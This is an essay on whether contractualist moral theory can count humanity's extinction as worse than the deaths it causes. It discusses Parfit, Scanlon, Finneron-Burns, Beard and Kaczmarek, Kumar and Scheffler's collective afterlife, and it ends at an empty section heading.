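# Whether contractualism can count the loss of humanity's future as more than individual deaths

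## Contractualism and the question extinction puts to it

Contractualism is a theory about what makes acts wrong. The best-known version is in T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Roughly, an act is wrong if no one could justify it to each person it affects, taken one at a time. Many philosophers prefer this to utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total well-being, because utilitarianism may allow sacrificing a few people for small gains to many. But human extinction is a difficult case for contractualism, because much of what would be lost is in lives that would never begin, and it is hard to see how someone who never exists could be owed a justification.

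The usual way into the problem is a comparison by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, set three outcomes side by side:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive;
3. a nuclear war that kills all of them.

Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two steps is bigger. He thought most people would pick the step from peace to the war that kills 99% of people, but he believed the step from there to extinction was "very much greater".

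If only deaths mattered, most people would be right by a wide margin, since the first step involves ninety-nine times as many deaths as the second. Parfit disagreed because of how much time humanity may have left. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were compressed into one day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second (5,000 years out of a billion comes to about 0.4 seconds). If 1% of people survive a war, the rest of that history may still happen.

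He expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the enormous loss of possible happiness, as Henry Sidgwick did in the nineteenth century when he called the destruction of mankind the greatest conceivable crime. Other people care little about the sum of happiness and a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would say that the highest achievements in these areas lie in centuries to come. Both reasons concern what the world would contain and neither belongs to any particular person, so a contractualist cannot simply adopt them.

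### How reasonable rejection works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes Scanlon's formula in full. An act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". The test is whether someone *could* reasonably object, not whether anyone does, and it involves no actual bargaining.

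We apply the formula by considering a principle from the standpoint of each person whom its general acceptance would affect. These are the people free to act on it, those affected by such actions, and those whom a stricter rule would burden. Someone in one of these positions may have a reason, called a complaint, to reject the principle because of how it would affect her.

Having a complaint against a principle isn't enough to make rejecting it reasonable. Suppose a principle would leave Ann with a broken finger, while every alternative would cause Ben to lose a leg. Ann has a complaint, but she can't reasonably reject the principle, because the alternatives are so much worse for Ben. This conclusion comes from comparing her complaint with his, without adding up harms across people.

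Complaints can also be about things other than well-being. Someone who is given a burden because of her race may be no worse off than someone given the same burden by lot, but she has an extra objection, because the rule treats her race as a reason to burden her. This is still a personal reason, meaning one drawn from someone's own well-being, claims or status. So a further objection to extinction need not be about harm.

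Contractualism allows only personal reasons as grounds for rejecting a principle. Scanlon holds that "impersonal values are not themselves grounds for reasonable rejection". An impersonal value is one that is not tied to any particular individual's well-being, claims or status. The total happiness in the world is an example, because it is made up of people's well-being but is not the well-being of anyone in particular. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) gives natural beauty and cultural goods as other examples. Impersonal values include what both of Parfit's groups had in mind, at least so long as the happiness and the achievements are goods the world would lack rather than goods someone has a claim to.

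Scanlon defends this rule partly by definition. His formula describes only the part of morality that concerns what people owe to one another, and a reason for rejecting a principle has to correspond to some form of concern owed to an individual. He thinks morality extends beyond this part. He says, for example, that people have reason to prevent an animal's pain, and that ignoring it is a moral fault.

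### One complaint at a time

The other rule is the individualist restriction, which requires contractualists to compare complaints one by one and never sum them. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug. She can give it to a patient who will otherwise die, or split it among a very large number of people who each have a headache. Someone who adds harms together will conclude that enough headaches outweigh the death. A contractualist instead makes pairwise comparisons between the dying patient's complaint and each headache sufferer's, and the patient's is always stronger. Adding more sufferers doesn't change the result, because it doesn't make any one person's complaint stronger.

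Scanlon gives the example of Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station while a football match is on the air. The station would have to cut off part of the match to spare him an hour of severe pain. Scanlon says it should do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose the combined pleasure of the audience.

This is a large part of the theory's appeal, and Parfit thought it was a mistake. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, a 2016 talk published after his death, he called Scanlon's two rules the Impersonalist and Individualist Restrictions, and he wanted Scanlon to drop both. He offered a medical case against the Individualist Restriction. Jack and a million other people will all die at 30. Doctors can either give Jack forty more years, or give Jack and everyone else five more years each. Jack's complaint at losing the forty-year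 treatment is far stronger than anyone's complaint at losing five years, so under the strict rule the doctors must treat Jack alone. Parfit called that "clearly false", and it is hard to disagree. He thought utilitarians go wrong over cases like Jones's because they ignore how benefits are distributed, not because they count people.

Contractualists can accept the awkward verdict or look for another way to avoid it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some keep the restriction because they think contractualism could not otherwise escape the extreme demands that utilitarianism makes. Keeping it still has a real drawback, which matters for extinction, where the numbers on one side are as large as they could be.

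### When complaints are equal

Scanlon does think the number of people can matter in one case, as a tie-breaker when the complaints on both sides are equally strong.

A case from Doggett (2009), *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, illustrates Scanlon's argument. Alan, Bob and Christine will die without a medicine. Alan needs all of it, while Bob and Christine need half each. Christine can't complain that two people will die if Alan gets the medicine, because that isn't something that happens to her. But she can complain about a principle that lets the rescuer choose either group. If only Alan and Bob were there, the rescuer could save either one. If the rescuer may still choose either way when Christine's life is also at stake, she can say that the principle treats her as if she were absent. Scanlon also puts the point in terms of balance: the reason to save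 Bob offsets the reason to save Alan, leaving the reason to save Christine unopposed.

Doggett thinks the complaint fails. Even if the rescuer may save either group, Christine's presence changes what he may do, since he is now allowed to save her, and must save her if he saves Bob. Alan and Bob make the same kind of difference. Doggett says that insisting her arrival ought to *require* saving the pair just asserts the conclusion. He also rejects the balancing argument.

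Doggett seems right that the argument about being ignored proves less than Scanlon hoped. Many contractualists still want to conclude that numbers can break ties, and extinction shows why. If numbers cannot break ties, a rescuer who can save either one stranger or all the rest of humanity, but not both, may save the stranger. With the tie-breaker, he must save humanity. This is surely the right answer, though the reasoning is the same as for saving Bob and Christine.

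Scanlon's second qualification is that numbers may also count when one burden is not much smaller than another. Later writers have developed this into partial aggregation, the view that weaker complaints can be added up if each is close enough in strength to the complaint they compete with.

### Bad outcomes and wrong acts

A contractualist can still agree with Parfit about how *bad* extinction would be. Scanlon accepts that outcomes can be impersonally better or worse, and that people can have strong reasons to bring about the better ones. He denies only that such reasons are grounds for rejecting a principle, and so that they settle whether an act is wrong in his sense. Darwall makes the same distinction in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, a review of Scanlon's essays. He says the basic issue is what grounds people's interests give them for accepting or rejecting principles, and that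 the value of outcomes is relevant only through those grounds.

An outcome can be about as bad as possible without anyone having wronged anybody. This would be true if an asteroid that no one could have stopped ended humanity tomorrow.

So the puzzle is about acts and policies, including the policy of doing nothing. Since Scanlon's formula sorts acts into wrong and not wrong, it may not be obvious what it would mean for extinction to "count for more" than individual deaths. The natural reading goes by the strength of complaints. Extinction counts for more if someone's objection to a principle that allows it is stronger than an objection to an ordinary death, strong enough to defeat competing complaints that an ordinary death would not defeat. (An outcome could also count for more through the tie-breaker, or outside the theory of wrongness altogether.)

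### Why the problem is sharper than it looks

If a principle permits killing one stranger, her complaint against it is that she would lose her life. A principle that permits killing everyone faces about eight billion complaints, but on the face of it, the strongest is still that someone would lose her life.

Both principles fail, as any contractualist can readily say. The difficulty arises when preventing extinction would place a burden on someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a case, suggested by Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years less a day. Strict pairwise comparison favours sparing the one. The same reasoning applies to extinction. Suppose that the only way to save humanity is to leave one person to a fate somewhat worse than death. Her complaint is stronger than any single complaint on the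 other side, so on the strict view she could reasonably reject a principle that told us to save everyone else, which few people will believe. Partial aggregation would block this conclusion in many cases by letting deaths add up against a fate only a little worse, but it would still add up only deaths.

Contractualism also handles Parfit's three outcomes badly. At the step from peace to the 99% war, each person who would die can complain of losing her life. At the step from the 99% war to extinction, the remaining 1% have the same complaint. The other 99% have no complaint about this second step if they would die either way. The strongest complaint is therefore the same at both steps. If the number of complainants then breaks the tie, the first step counts as worse, contrary to Parfit's view, because it has ninety-nine complainants for every one at the second.

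Giving up the individualist restriction would therefore not be enough to reach Parfit's view, because someone who added up all the complaints of the living would also find the first step far worse. The restriction's ban on adding complaints explains why eight billion deaths make no stronger a complaint than one, but the future is left out because every complaint so far has come from a person who is alive when the war begins and concerns only that person's own death.

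Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, works through the question from a contractualist perspective and ends up close to this position. She considers four things that might be wrong with extinction:

- it would prevent many people from being born;
- it would mean the loss of rational life and civilization;
- it would bring pain or death to people who exist;
- it would cause them psychological trauma.

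She argues that a contractualist can object to extinction only because of the pain or death and the trauma it would cause, which are both complaints of living people. If she is right, a painless extinction that nobody saw coming would be wrong because it killed people, and the loss of a billion years of humanity's future would not add to the wrong.

### Three ways extinction could count for more

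There are three places to look for something that Finneron-Burns's list leaves out or sets too low.

- *Further complainants.* The people alive at the time may not be the only ones with an objection. Possible people, who will exist only if humanity survives, might have one, and so might the dead.
- *A heavier complaint for each complainant.* Someone who dies along with everyone else may lose more than someone who dies while the world goes on.
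- *A reason that is nobody's complaint.* Humanity might be worth preserving for its own sake, whether or not its end wrongs anyone.

The last of these leads most directly to Parfit's ranking but is the hardest to fit into the theory. If Scanlon's restriction is kept, such a reason can't make an act wrong in the contractualist sense, but it could still bear on what people ought to do, all things considered. Parfit described such a version of Scanlon's view, on which an act that is wrong in the contractualist sense might still be justified because it would prevent things from going much worse.

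Parfit preferred to drop the restriction. He granted that Scanlon may define "wrong" in a sense that makes impersonal reasons irrelevant. But he argued that a theory of wrongness should also tell us which acts are blameworthy and give others grounds for indignation, and that no definition can show that the badness of an outcome is irrelevant to those questions. This is a good objection to the argument from definition, but it does not address the other motive for the restriction, which is to keep the theory distinct from consequentialism. If everyone can reject a principle because it makes the world worse, the theory's results move towards those of rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow whichever rules would have the best consequences. Parfit welcomed that, but most contractualists who came to Scanlon for an alternative to consequentialism would not.

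A heavier complaint raises no such worry. Pairwise comparison is sensitive to how much each person stands to lose, so if a person would lose more by dying in an extinction than by dying an ordinary death, the difference counts even if she is the only one who loses more. How much more she would have to lose to outweigh many ordinary deaths depends on the rule for adding up complaints. On the strict view, which forbids adding them up, a complaint even slightly stronger than a complaint of death would defeat any number of ordinary deaths. Under partial aggregation, a slightly stronger complaint would count for much less, because ordinary deaths are close enough in seriousness to be added up against it. On either view, the heavier complaint would reflect the difference between losing a thousand years of future and losing a billion only if the living would themselves lose more in the second case.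 In practice, people choose between risks of extinction, which complicates all of this because a small change in a risk may support only a weak complaint.

Counting future people as complainants could add a huge number of complaints against extinction, since a future of a billion years might hold vastly more people than are alive today. But under the individualist restriction, their number matters only if each has a complaint about as strong as a complaint of death. If a person who never comes to exist has a weaker complaint, then a trillion such people are in the position of the headache sufferers, and each of them loses to one dying patient. If the complaint is about as strong, the two sides tie, the numbers break the tie, and the future outweighs any group of people now alive. Partial aggregation only widens the range of complaints that count as close enough in strength for numbers to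 matter.

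## Whether people who would never be born can complain

*What We Owe to Future People* (Finneron-Burns 2015), a doctoral thesis on contractualism and later generations, divides people who don't exist yet into actual people, who will certainly exist, and possible people, who may never exist because their existence depends on what we choose. Scanlon similarly limits the people we can wrong to "all those who do, have, or will actually exist" (quoted in Martin 2024, *Navigating Nonidentity*). That includes someone born in 2300, but not someone who would have been born in 2300 if humanity hadn't died out in 2200.

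### Finneron-Burns's arguments

In her 2017 paper on extinction, Finneron-Burns gives two arguments for leaving possible people out. The first is about burdens and starts from a principle that permits us not to create a possible person, X.

1. We wrong a person only by failing to take her interests into account.
2. We take a person's interests into account by considering the burdens a principle would place on her.
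3. If we follow this principle and don't create X, there is no X to bear any burden.
4. So we owe a justification only to people who do or will exist, since only they can bear a principle's burdens.

It follows that X has no grounds to reject the principle, however good her life would have been.

The other argument is about interests, and it draws on the philosopher Rivka Weinberg.

1. Something disadvantages a person only if it sets back her interests.
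2. Only someone who exists has interests.
3. Existence is not itself an interest. It is what a person needs in order to have any.
4. So we don't disadvantage X by not creating her.

Finneron-Burns also thinks that letting possible people complain would have absurd results, because almost anything we do affects who is born (the paralysis objection). If your parents had conceived a month earlier or later, their child would have come from a different egg and been someone else. Finneron-Burns points out that even going for a walk can change when a child is conceived. So if possible people could object to not being created, "even basic, everyday activities would be morally wrong", as she put it in a 2016 paper. In a footnote to the 2017 paper, she adds that the result depends on how much weight we give to the good of existing.

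These facts about conception make her thesis's definition of actual people awkward, because if a walk can change who is born, hardly anyone who will be alive in 2300 is *certain* to exist. Scanlon's wording works better, since it covers everyone who is in fact born, whatever choices led to their birth.

### Parfit on complainants and benefits

These arguments rely on the more general claim that an act can't be wrong unless there is or will be someone it has wronged. Parfit (2017) called this the No Complainants Claim in his unfinished essay *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. He granted that the claim has moral force and connected it with Scanlon. If people can reject a principle only when accepting it would be worse for them in some way, then we do nothing wrong by failing to create happy people.

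The No Complainants Claim doesn't require that a wrong act make anyone worse off, since an act can wrong people without making them worse off. Parfit also considered a stricter principle, that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one, but he thought the non-identity problem refuted it.

Parfit illustrated the problem with a woman called Clare. If Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that causes no trouble until it kills him at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think Clare should wait. But if she doesn't, her decision isn't worse for the child she has. His life is likely to be well worth living, and he would never have existed if she had waited. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a community picks a cheap energy policy that warms the planet. Over several centuries, the choice changes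 who meets whom and when they have children. The people who later suffer the floods and droughts would not have existed under the cleaner policy, so it is hard to say that the cheap policy was worse for them.

Parfit's solution begins with Jeff McMahan's idea that creating someone with a life worth living gives that person an "existential benefit". It is good for her, even though never existing would not have been worse for her. Parfit defended this by comparing happy lives with miserable ones. If we create Sam and he then suffers for fifty years, that is surely bad for him, although he would not have been better off if we hadn't created him, since he would not have existed. If a wretched life can be bad for someone without being worse for him than never existing, Parfit argued, a happy life can be good for someone without being better for him than never existing.

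This leads to his Wide Principle, on which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have, even if the people are different. Clare's child benefits from his forty years, but the child she could have had instead would have benefited more from eighty.

The essay opens with a case in which everyone takes a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children, so human history ends when they die. Parfit thought this outcome would probably be much worse than humanity's survival. He also thought choosing it would be wrong, because the treatment would be much less good for these people than humanity's survival would be for the many people who could come later. He said the same about increasing or ignoring risks of extinction.

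A contractualist can't adopt this verdict as it stands. The Wide Principle ranks outcomes, and Parfit said he was setting aside the question of which acts are wrong when he came to the No Complainants Claim. He promised to return to the claim but never did. His verdict also seems to depend on adding up benefits across a great many people. If we compare people one at a time, each living person who gives up the treatment loses more than nine hundred years, while each person born as a result gains perhaps eighty. So even if we include possible people in the comparison, each living person has more at stake than any of them.

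### Beard and Kaczmarek's reply

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) try to connect existential benefits to the wrongness of extinction. They object to the second step of the argument about burdens on the grounds that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens, so we can fail to take someone's interests into account by not benefiting her.

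1. If humanity survives, X will exist, have a good life and be glad of it. This outcome is good for X.
2. If humanity dies out, nothing good happens to X, though she is no worse off either.
3. So if we let humanity die out, we deny X a benefit we could have given her.
4. Denying someone a benefit can be a ground for rejecting a principle, just as burdening her can.

Only the interests X has in the outcome where she exists count here. We therefore don't have to attribute interests to a non-existent person, which Finneron-Burns finds incoherent.

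Beard and Kaczmarek reply to the argument about interests that nobody needs to claim an interest in existence itself, because what matters to a person is the kind of life she has. If we created someone whose life was nothing but misery, we would be acting against her interests, and they suspect that Finneron-Burns would agree. If so, we can't disqualify a benefit or burden just because it comes from creating someone. They think the rest of the argument about interests assumes that only burdens count, and so depends on the argument about burdens.

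Some philosophers hold that never existing has the same value for a person as a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad. On that view, X would be worse off unborn. Beard and Kaczmarek reject this view because it is open to the paralysis objection. Everyone we failed to create would have the same grievance as a person forced to live a neutral life when she could have had a good one.

They are right that Scanlon's formula doesn't restrict complaints to burdens. As they say, it usually makes no difference whether we call something a burden or the denial of a benefit. A patient who misses out on a treatment has a complaint either way.

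But the patient exists and has to go without the treatment, and the child with the miserable life exists in the outcome where we treat her badly. X has no complaint in either outcome, because she receives the benefit if humanity survives and never exists if it dies out. A contractualist can say this without denying that happy lives are good for the people who live them.

Beard and Kaczmarek also go further than Parfit when they write that failing to create X would be bad for her and a kind of harm. Parfit held that never existing "could not even be bad for us", since there would be no us. Without the claim about harm, they can still say that creating X would have been good for her and that we chose not to do it. Parfit thought we have moral reasons to do things people will be grateful for, and that these differ in degree from our reasons not to harm people. Whether we *owe* it to X to act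 on those reasons is a separate question, and Finneron-Burns denies that we do.

Beard and Kaczmarek say their arguments would not force a contractualist to change her mind, and that leaving possible people out is one of many legitimate positions. That seems fair. Scanlon's theory doesn't strictly rule out complaints from possible people, but the reasons for accepting them are not compelling.

### Paralysis and childlessness

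If a contractualist accepts complaints from people who would never be born, every principle may seem open to rejection, because under any principle some possible people are never born.

Beard and Kaczmarek reply that this depends on how strong the complaints are, and that it would be ad hoc to exclude possible people just because their claims are hard to weigh. A simpler reply is that alternative principles face complaints too. If you keep a friend talking at the door, she may later conceive a different child. The child she would otherwise have had can complain about a principle that lets you chat, but the child conceived after the chat would have an equally strong complaint about a principle that forbids it. So you may go on talking.

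This works only when the number of people stays the same. Suppose a couple decide not to have a child who would have had a good life. Her complaint is that she misses out on a whole life, while the couple's complaint against having to create her is that they would have to raise a child they don't want. If missing out on a life counted as much as losing one, many couples who choose to have no children, or to stop at two, would be acting wrongly, which few people would accept.

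Beard and Kaczmarek can avoid this problem by using their suggestion that existing people's claims have priority over claims to be created, though they leave open how much priority. If it is absolute, a couple may remain childless for any reason, but we may also let humanity die out whenever saving it would burden a living person at all. For example, the burden of a small tax for asteroid defence would outweigh the complaints of everyone who might ever have been born.

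If the priority is not absolute, the individualist restriction creates a problem. Someone who is never born because of extinction misses out on the same thing as a child whom a couple decide not to have, and her complaint doesn't become stronger because a trillion others share it. The two complaints must therefore have the same strength, which has to be low enough that couples may choose not to have children and high enough to matter when we weigh extinction against burdens on the living.

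It seems that a possible person's complaint could be strong enough to defeat a taxpayer's complaint about funding asteroid defence, but still lose to a reluctant parent's complaint about being made to have children. People have strong reasons to want to decide for themselves whether to have children, and Beard and Kaczmarek note that many people think nothing could justify requiring anyone to have them. A principle that made people have children would burden them much more than one that made them pay for asteroid defence.

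Complaints from possible people would add something to the case against extinction, though less than Parfit wanted, since the number of possible people matters only if each has a complaint about as strong as a complaint of death. A defender might say that people may remain childless even if possible children have complaints this strong. Most of us think nobody is required to give a kidney to save a stranger, so control over one's own body can apparently defeat even a complaint of death, and perhaps also an equally strong complaint from a possible child.

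But sometimes no one would have to bear or raise a child against their will. Suppose a couple want a baby and need a sperm donor, and the only suitable man would have to give up an afternoon. If the possible child's complaint were about as strong as a complaint about dying, his refusal would be about as hard to justify as refusing to throw a rope to someone drowning. I doubt anyone thinks it would be that hard to justify.

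So if possible people have complaints, those complaints are probably so much weaker than a complaint about dying that no number of them could outweigh one death, even under partial aggregation.

### People whose identity depends on our choices

People who *will* exist are better placed to complain than people who never will, but contractualists first have to deal with the non-identity problem. The people who live through droughts caused by a policy of using cheap energy would not have existed without that policy. If that means they have no complaint, we do not wrong them by ruining the climate.

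Rahul Kumar has developed the best-known contractualist answer, which Martin discusses in detail. It builds on Scanlon's practice of judging a principle from the standpoint of each position it affects. For example, we can work out what employers owe their employees by considering what an employee typically has reason to want, without knowing who the employees are. An employer who breaks the resulting principle wrongs whoever works for him.

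Kumar treats "person living in the further future" as a standpoint too. Anyone in that position has reason to want a climate she can live in, so she can reject a principle that lets us wreck it for small gains. If we wreck it anyway, we wrong whoever is then alive. Each of them owes her existence to our policy, but Kumar thinks this fact about her in particular is irrelevant to what we owe her. Scanlon has suggested something similar, though he admitted that he had no worked-out view, and Finneron-Burns supports Kumar's approach.

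Martin argues that the approach fails on either of two readings. On the first, the reason to object belongs to the standpoint itself. We would then owe things to types of people, whereas contractualism is supposed to be about what we owe to people. On the second, the reason belongs to a particular future person, and it is that people of her type do worse under the policy than people of that type would have done otherwise. Martin thinks the future person doesn't have this reason on her own behalf, because she herself does no worse.

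She gives the example of a health service that can fund only one of two treatments for a painful disease. Treatment A works better, treatment B is cheaper, and they suit different patients. If the service funds B, "future patients" do worse than they would have done under A. But a patient whom only B can help has no complaint about getting it. Martin accepts that things are different if a patient doesn't know which treatment would suit her, since for all she knows she could have had A. No one is in that situation with the ruined and unruined climates, because no one who lives in one could have lived in the other.

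Katz (2018) reaches a similar conclusion in *Contractualism, Person-Affecting Wrongness and the Non-identity Problem*. He agrees that reasoning about general principles avoids the considerations that cause the problem, but he thinks this shows only that the act is impersonally wrong, not that it wrongs any particular person.

Martin's example is less decisive than it looks. The patient who can only have B is already in pain and needs treatment, so it would be strange for her to object to B. A future person has no matching need to be created, at least if Weinberg is right that existence is not an interest, and Martin doesn't claim that she does. Without that need, the comparison shows only that the policy doesn't make the future person worse off. That person might still complain that dying of thirst at forty is bad for her, whatever the alternative would have been. Martin sets such non-comparative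 complaints aside, though she thinks they deserve a closer look.

Even if Kumar is right, appealing to standpoints probably doesn't give people who never exist a complaint. His approach works because someone will occupy the standpoint of a future person, even if we can't yet say who, but nobody will if humanity dies out soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about a principle of ignoring extinction risks and attending only to present needs. If extinction follows, no future person, "particular or representative", has the standing to reject the principle. Finneron-Burns adds that a standpoint can't include an interest in existing.

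The fact that we can wrong people without harming them doesn't show that people who would never be born can complain. A drunk driver who just misses a pedestrian has wronged her, although she is unhurt. Beard and Kaczmarek mention an argument of this kind, in which the absence of a burden is no more of an obstacle when the person doesn't exist. But the pedestrian does exist, and the driver could have injured her. If one generation takes a reckless gamble with extinction and gets lucky, the people born a century later also exist, so in principle the gamblers could have wronged them. But the gamble exposed them only to a chance of never being born, and calling that a risk *to them* assumes that never being born would have been a loss.

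### A later asteroid

Some extinctions we could prevent would happen far in the future. Finneron-Burns describes an asteroid that people could divert long before it hits the Earth. Suppose the impact is due in 2300. The people it would kill don't exist yet, but they will, and they can object to a principle that lets us ignore the asteroid. Their objection is the same one we would have if it were due next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about someone who builds a power plant that will leak radiation long afterwards. It makes sense for the builder to ask whether the people harmed by the leak could reasonably object.

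So contractualists don't have to be indifferent to an extinction that is centuries away, even if they reject every complaint from possible people.

There is a complication, because the non-identity problem comes up here as well. A programme to divert the asteroid would change where people worked and whom they met, and after nearly three centuries it would probably have changed the identity of everyone alive. The people who would die in 2300 if we did nothing would therefore not have existed if we had acted. To say that we wrong them, contractualists need Kumar's standpoints or some other solution. (They wouldn't need one if it were still possible to divert the asteroid in 2299, since the people it would kill would already be alive.)

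If there were no solution, someone could bury a bomb with a long enough timer and wrong none of the people it killed, provided that burying it had affected who was born and that their lives were worth living until it went off. That would be very hard to accept. Contractualists need to explain why burying the bomb is wrong, whatever they think about extinction.

If people who are not yet born can complain, those killed by an asteroid in 2300 have full complaints of death. But the absence of later generations adds nothing to each victim's complaint, which would be just as strong if a few thousand others survived and rebuilt civilization. We could also avoid these complaints without stopping the asteroid, by making sure that no one was alive when it hit. People who wanted children before then would object, but no one would exist in 2300 to complain.

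## Scheffler's case that present lives depend on later ones

Even if people who would never be born can't complain about extinction, the people already alive may have more to lose than their lives. Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, has given the fullest account of this further loss. In *The Afterlife* (2012), a pair of lectures at Berkeley, he argued that much of what we care about in our own lives depends on other people living after us. He calls this continued life of others the collective afterlife, to distinguish it from the personal afterlife of religion, which he doesn't believe in. *Death and the Afterlife* (Scheffler, 2013) contains these lectures, a third one, and replies by Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny.

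Scheffler is writing about what matters to people, not about what they owe each other, so his argument is not contractualist. Whether someone could base a complaint on it is a separate question.

### Two ways for humanity to end

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you know that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler thinks few of us would be indifferent to this just because we wouldn't live to see it. So things other than our own experiences matter to us. He also thinks few of us would weigh the end of joy and friendship against the end of torture and genocide before deciding whether to be sorry. He differs in this from the classical utilitarians Parfit had in mind, who would judge how bad extinction is by that very comparison.

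Some of our dismay would be on behalf of the people we love, who would be killed in the collision. Scheffler removes this source of dismay with a second scenario, borrowed from P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no one has recorded a birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still live as long as they otherwise would, but no one will come after them. We would then be upset only by what Kolodny, quoted in the John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox*, calls "the not-coming-to-be of mere strangers".

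James imagines that most people in this world become apathetic. They lose interest even in sex, and the British government opens pornography shops to revive it, in case the infertility is temporary. Scheffler admits that a novelist's guesses have no special authority, but he finds this one plausible in outline. His argument relies only on a more modest assumption, which he calls the afterlife conjecture. Under this conjecture, people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, no longer see reason to do many familiar things, and become emotionally detached from them.

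### Which activities would suffer

Scheffler thinks the end of humanity would affect different activities for different reasons:

- *Long-term projects.* A cure for cancer may be decades away, and most of its value lies in sparing a great many people over a long time. Doomsday makes success less likely and nearly worthless if it comes. The same goes for much scientific research, political activism and building.
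- *Work for an audience.* Novelists and historians usually have readers in mind, and there would soon be no readers.
- *Traditions and groups.* Part of the point of taking part in a tradition is to pass it on. People who work for the future of a nation or a community would know in advance that they will fail.
- *Having children.* Fewer people would want children who were certain to die within thirty days of their parents. In the infertile world, of course, nobody has the choice.
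- *Enjoyment.* Even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might be less rewarding, because our idea of a good life may assume that each life has a place in a chain of generations.

Scheffler answers the objection that it is trivial that people would give up on a goal they can't reach. He replies that the interesting fact is how readily people work towards goals they don't expect anyone to reach in their lifetimes. A seventy-year-old cancer researcher keeps working even though she knows she will probably die before there is a cure. She would be much more likely to stop if she learned that everyone else would die soon after her.

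The claim about enjoyment is the most speculative on the list. Scheffler says that people's reactions would probably vary more here than elsewhere, and his argument doesn't rely on this claim.

He also names some things that would still matter. People would want relief from severe pain as much as ever. Friendship would probably keep much of its importance, although friends might lose the interests they often share. The collective afterlife would matter too, since its absence is what everyone would be upset about. A move in a game, such as putting a hotel on a Monopoly square, has no importance outside the game, so the end of humanity can't take any away. But people may enjoy games as a rest from things that really matter, and if so, games might lose their appeal once little really mattered.

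### Whether people would in fact despair

The afterlife conjecture is a prediction about behaviour, and no published survey seems to have tested it directly. The radio programme To The Best Of Our Knowledge invited listeners to take a survey on the doomsday scenario, but the invitation included no results, and people who respond to such invitations aren't a representative sample.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* comes closest to a test, with a set of experiments on how bad people think extinction would be. One of them gave 1,251 British participants a version of Parfit's comparison of no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everybody. In the control group of 257, about 83% ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants which step was bigger, the one from the first outcome to the second or the one from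 the second to the third. Another group considered catastrophes that sterilized people instead of killing them, which is close to James's scenario. According to The Psychologist, around 45% of that group thought the step to extinction was bigger, significantly more than in the control group.

So when no one dies early, more people see the loss of the future as the worst part. That fits Scheffler's view that the end of humanity disturbs us apart from any deaths it involves. But more than half the group still disagreed. Participants were also asked how bad the outcomes were, not whether they would lose interest in their own lives, and someone can think extinction would be a disaster without losing that interest.

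*The Legacy Paradox* describes research on how people's goals change when they feel that time is running out. They tend to seek emotional comfort over knowledge, and old relationships over new ones. A study in Hong Kong before the handover to China found signs of this shift in people of various ages. If the prospect of humanity's end had the same effect, we would expect people to stop doing research but keep seeing their friends, which fits Scheffler's own list better than James's universal gloom. The comparison is loose, though, because the people of Hong Kong expected the city and its inhabitants to carry on.

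Scheffler also suspects that religious believers' faith in a personal afterlife may reconcile them too easily to the disappearance of life on Earth. PsyPost reports some experiments that bear on this. People who believed strongly in the soul were less inclined to agree with an article about the end of the world if they had first answered questions about symbolic immortality, living on through such things as one's children or work. The last experiment had only 144 participants, and agreeing with an article about the end of the world isn't the same as being at peace with it.

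### Whether they would be right to

People might despair and be mistaken. Scheffler therefore distinguishes three claims about how what matters depends on the collective afterlife:

1. If we stopped believing that others would live after us, many things would matter to us less (the attitudinal thesis).
2. Those things really are valuable only if others will live after us (the evaluative thesis).
3. We are justified in caring about them only if others will live after us (the justificatory thesis).

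The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the first. To show that we also tacitly accept the other two, Scheffler imagines that we could take a drug that made us falsely believe humanity would survive. We would then throw ourselves into our work again. But few of us would think the drug was as good as saving humanity, because we would expect it to leave us mistaken in thinking our work worthwhile. This suggests that we think the value of our work depends on the future and not on our confidence in it.

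Scheffler grants that we could accept all this and still be wrong, but he thinks it is implausible that we would be wrong about cancer research or about projects to keep a community going. He is less sure about intellectual work. He imagines a historian who loses faith in his planned research on Bulgarian military history once he learns that humanity is ending. The historian may be making a mistake, or he may have discovered that his research was only ever valuable as part of a longer human history.

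Wolf's reply concentrates on this question. According to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she agrees that the news would be disorienting at first, but sees no good reason we shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". We could still create beautiful things, become wiser and help each other. *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad* (2018), a paper in *Dialectica*, goes further. It accepts that our lives would lose some value without a collective afterlife, but argues that other meaningful projects might make up for the loss, so that no one's life need be worse overall. It might still be appropriate to lament that no one would come after us.

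Scheffler's lectures partly answer Wolf, because much of what Scheffler thinks would survive, such as relieving pain and looking after friends, is a way of helping each other. They disagree mainly about art and learning, and there Wolf seems to be right. If a string quartet plays beautifully and moves an audience of forty, it is hard to see why the performance would be worth less because no one will be playing quartets in a hundred years. Cancer research would lose value, because the people it was meant to help won't exist. So although people in an infertile world would be right to abandon some of their projects, many of them would be making a mistake if they gave up the rest.

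### Our own survival and the survival of strangers

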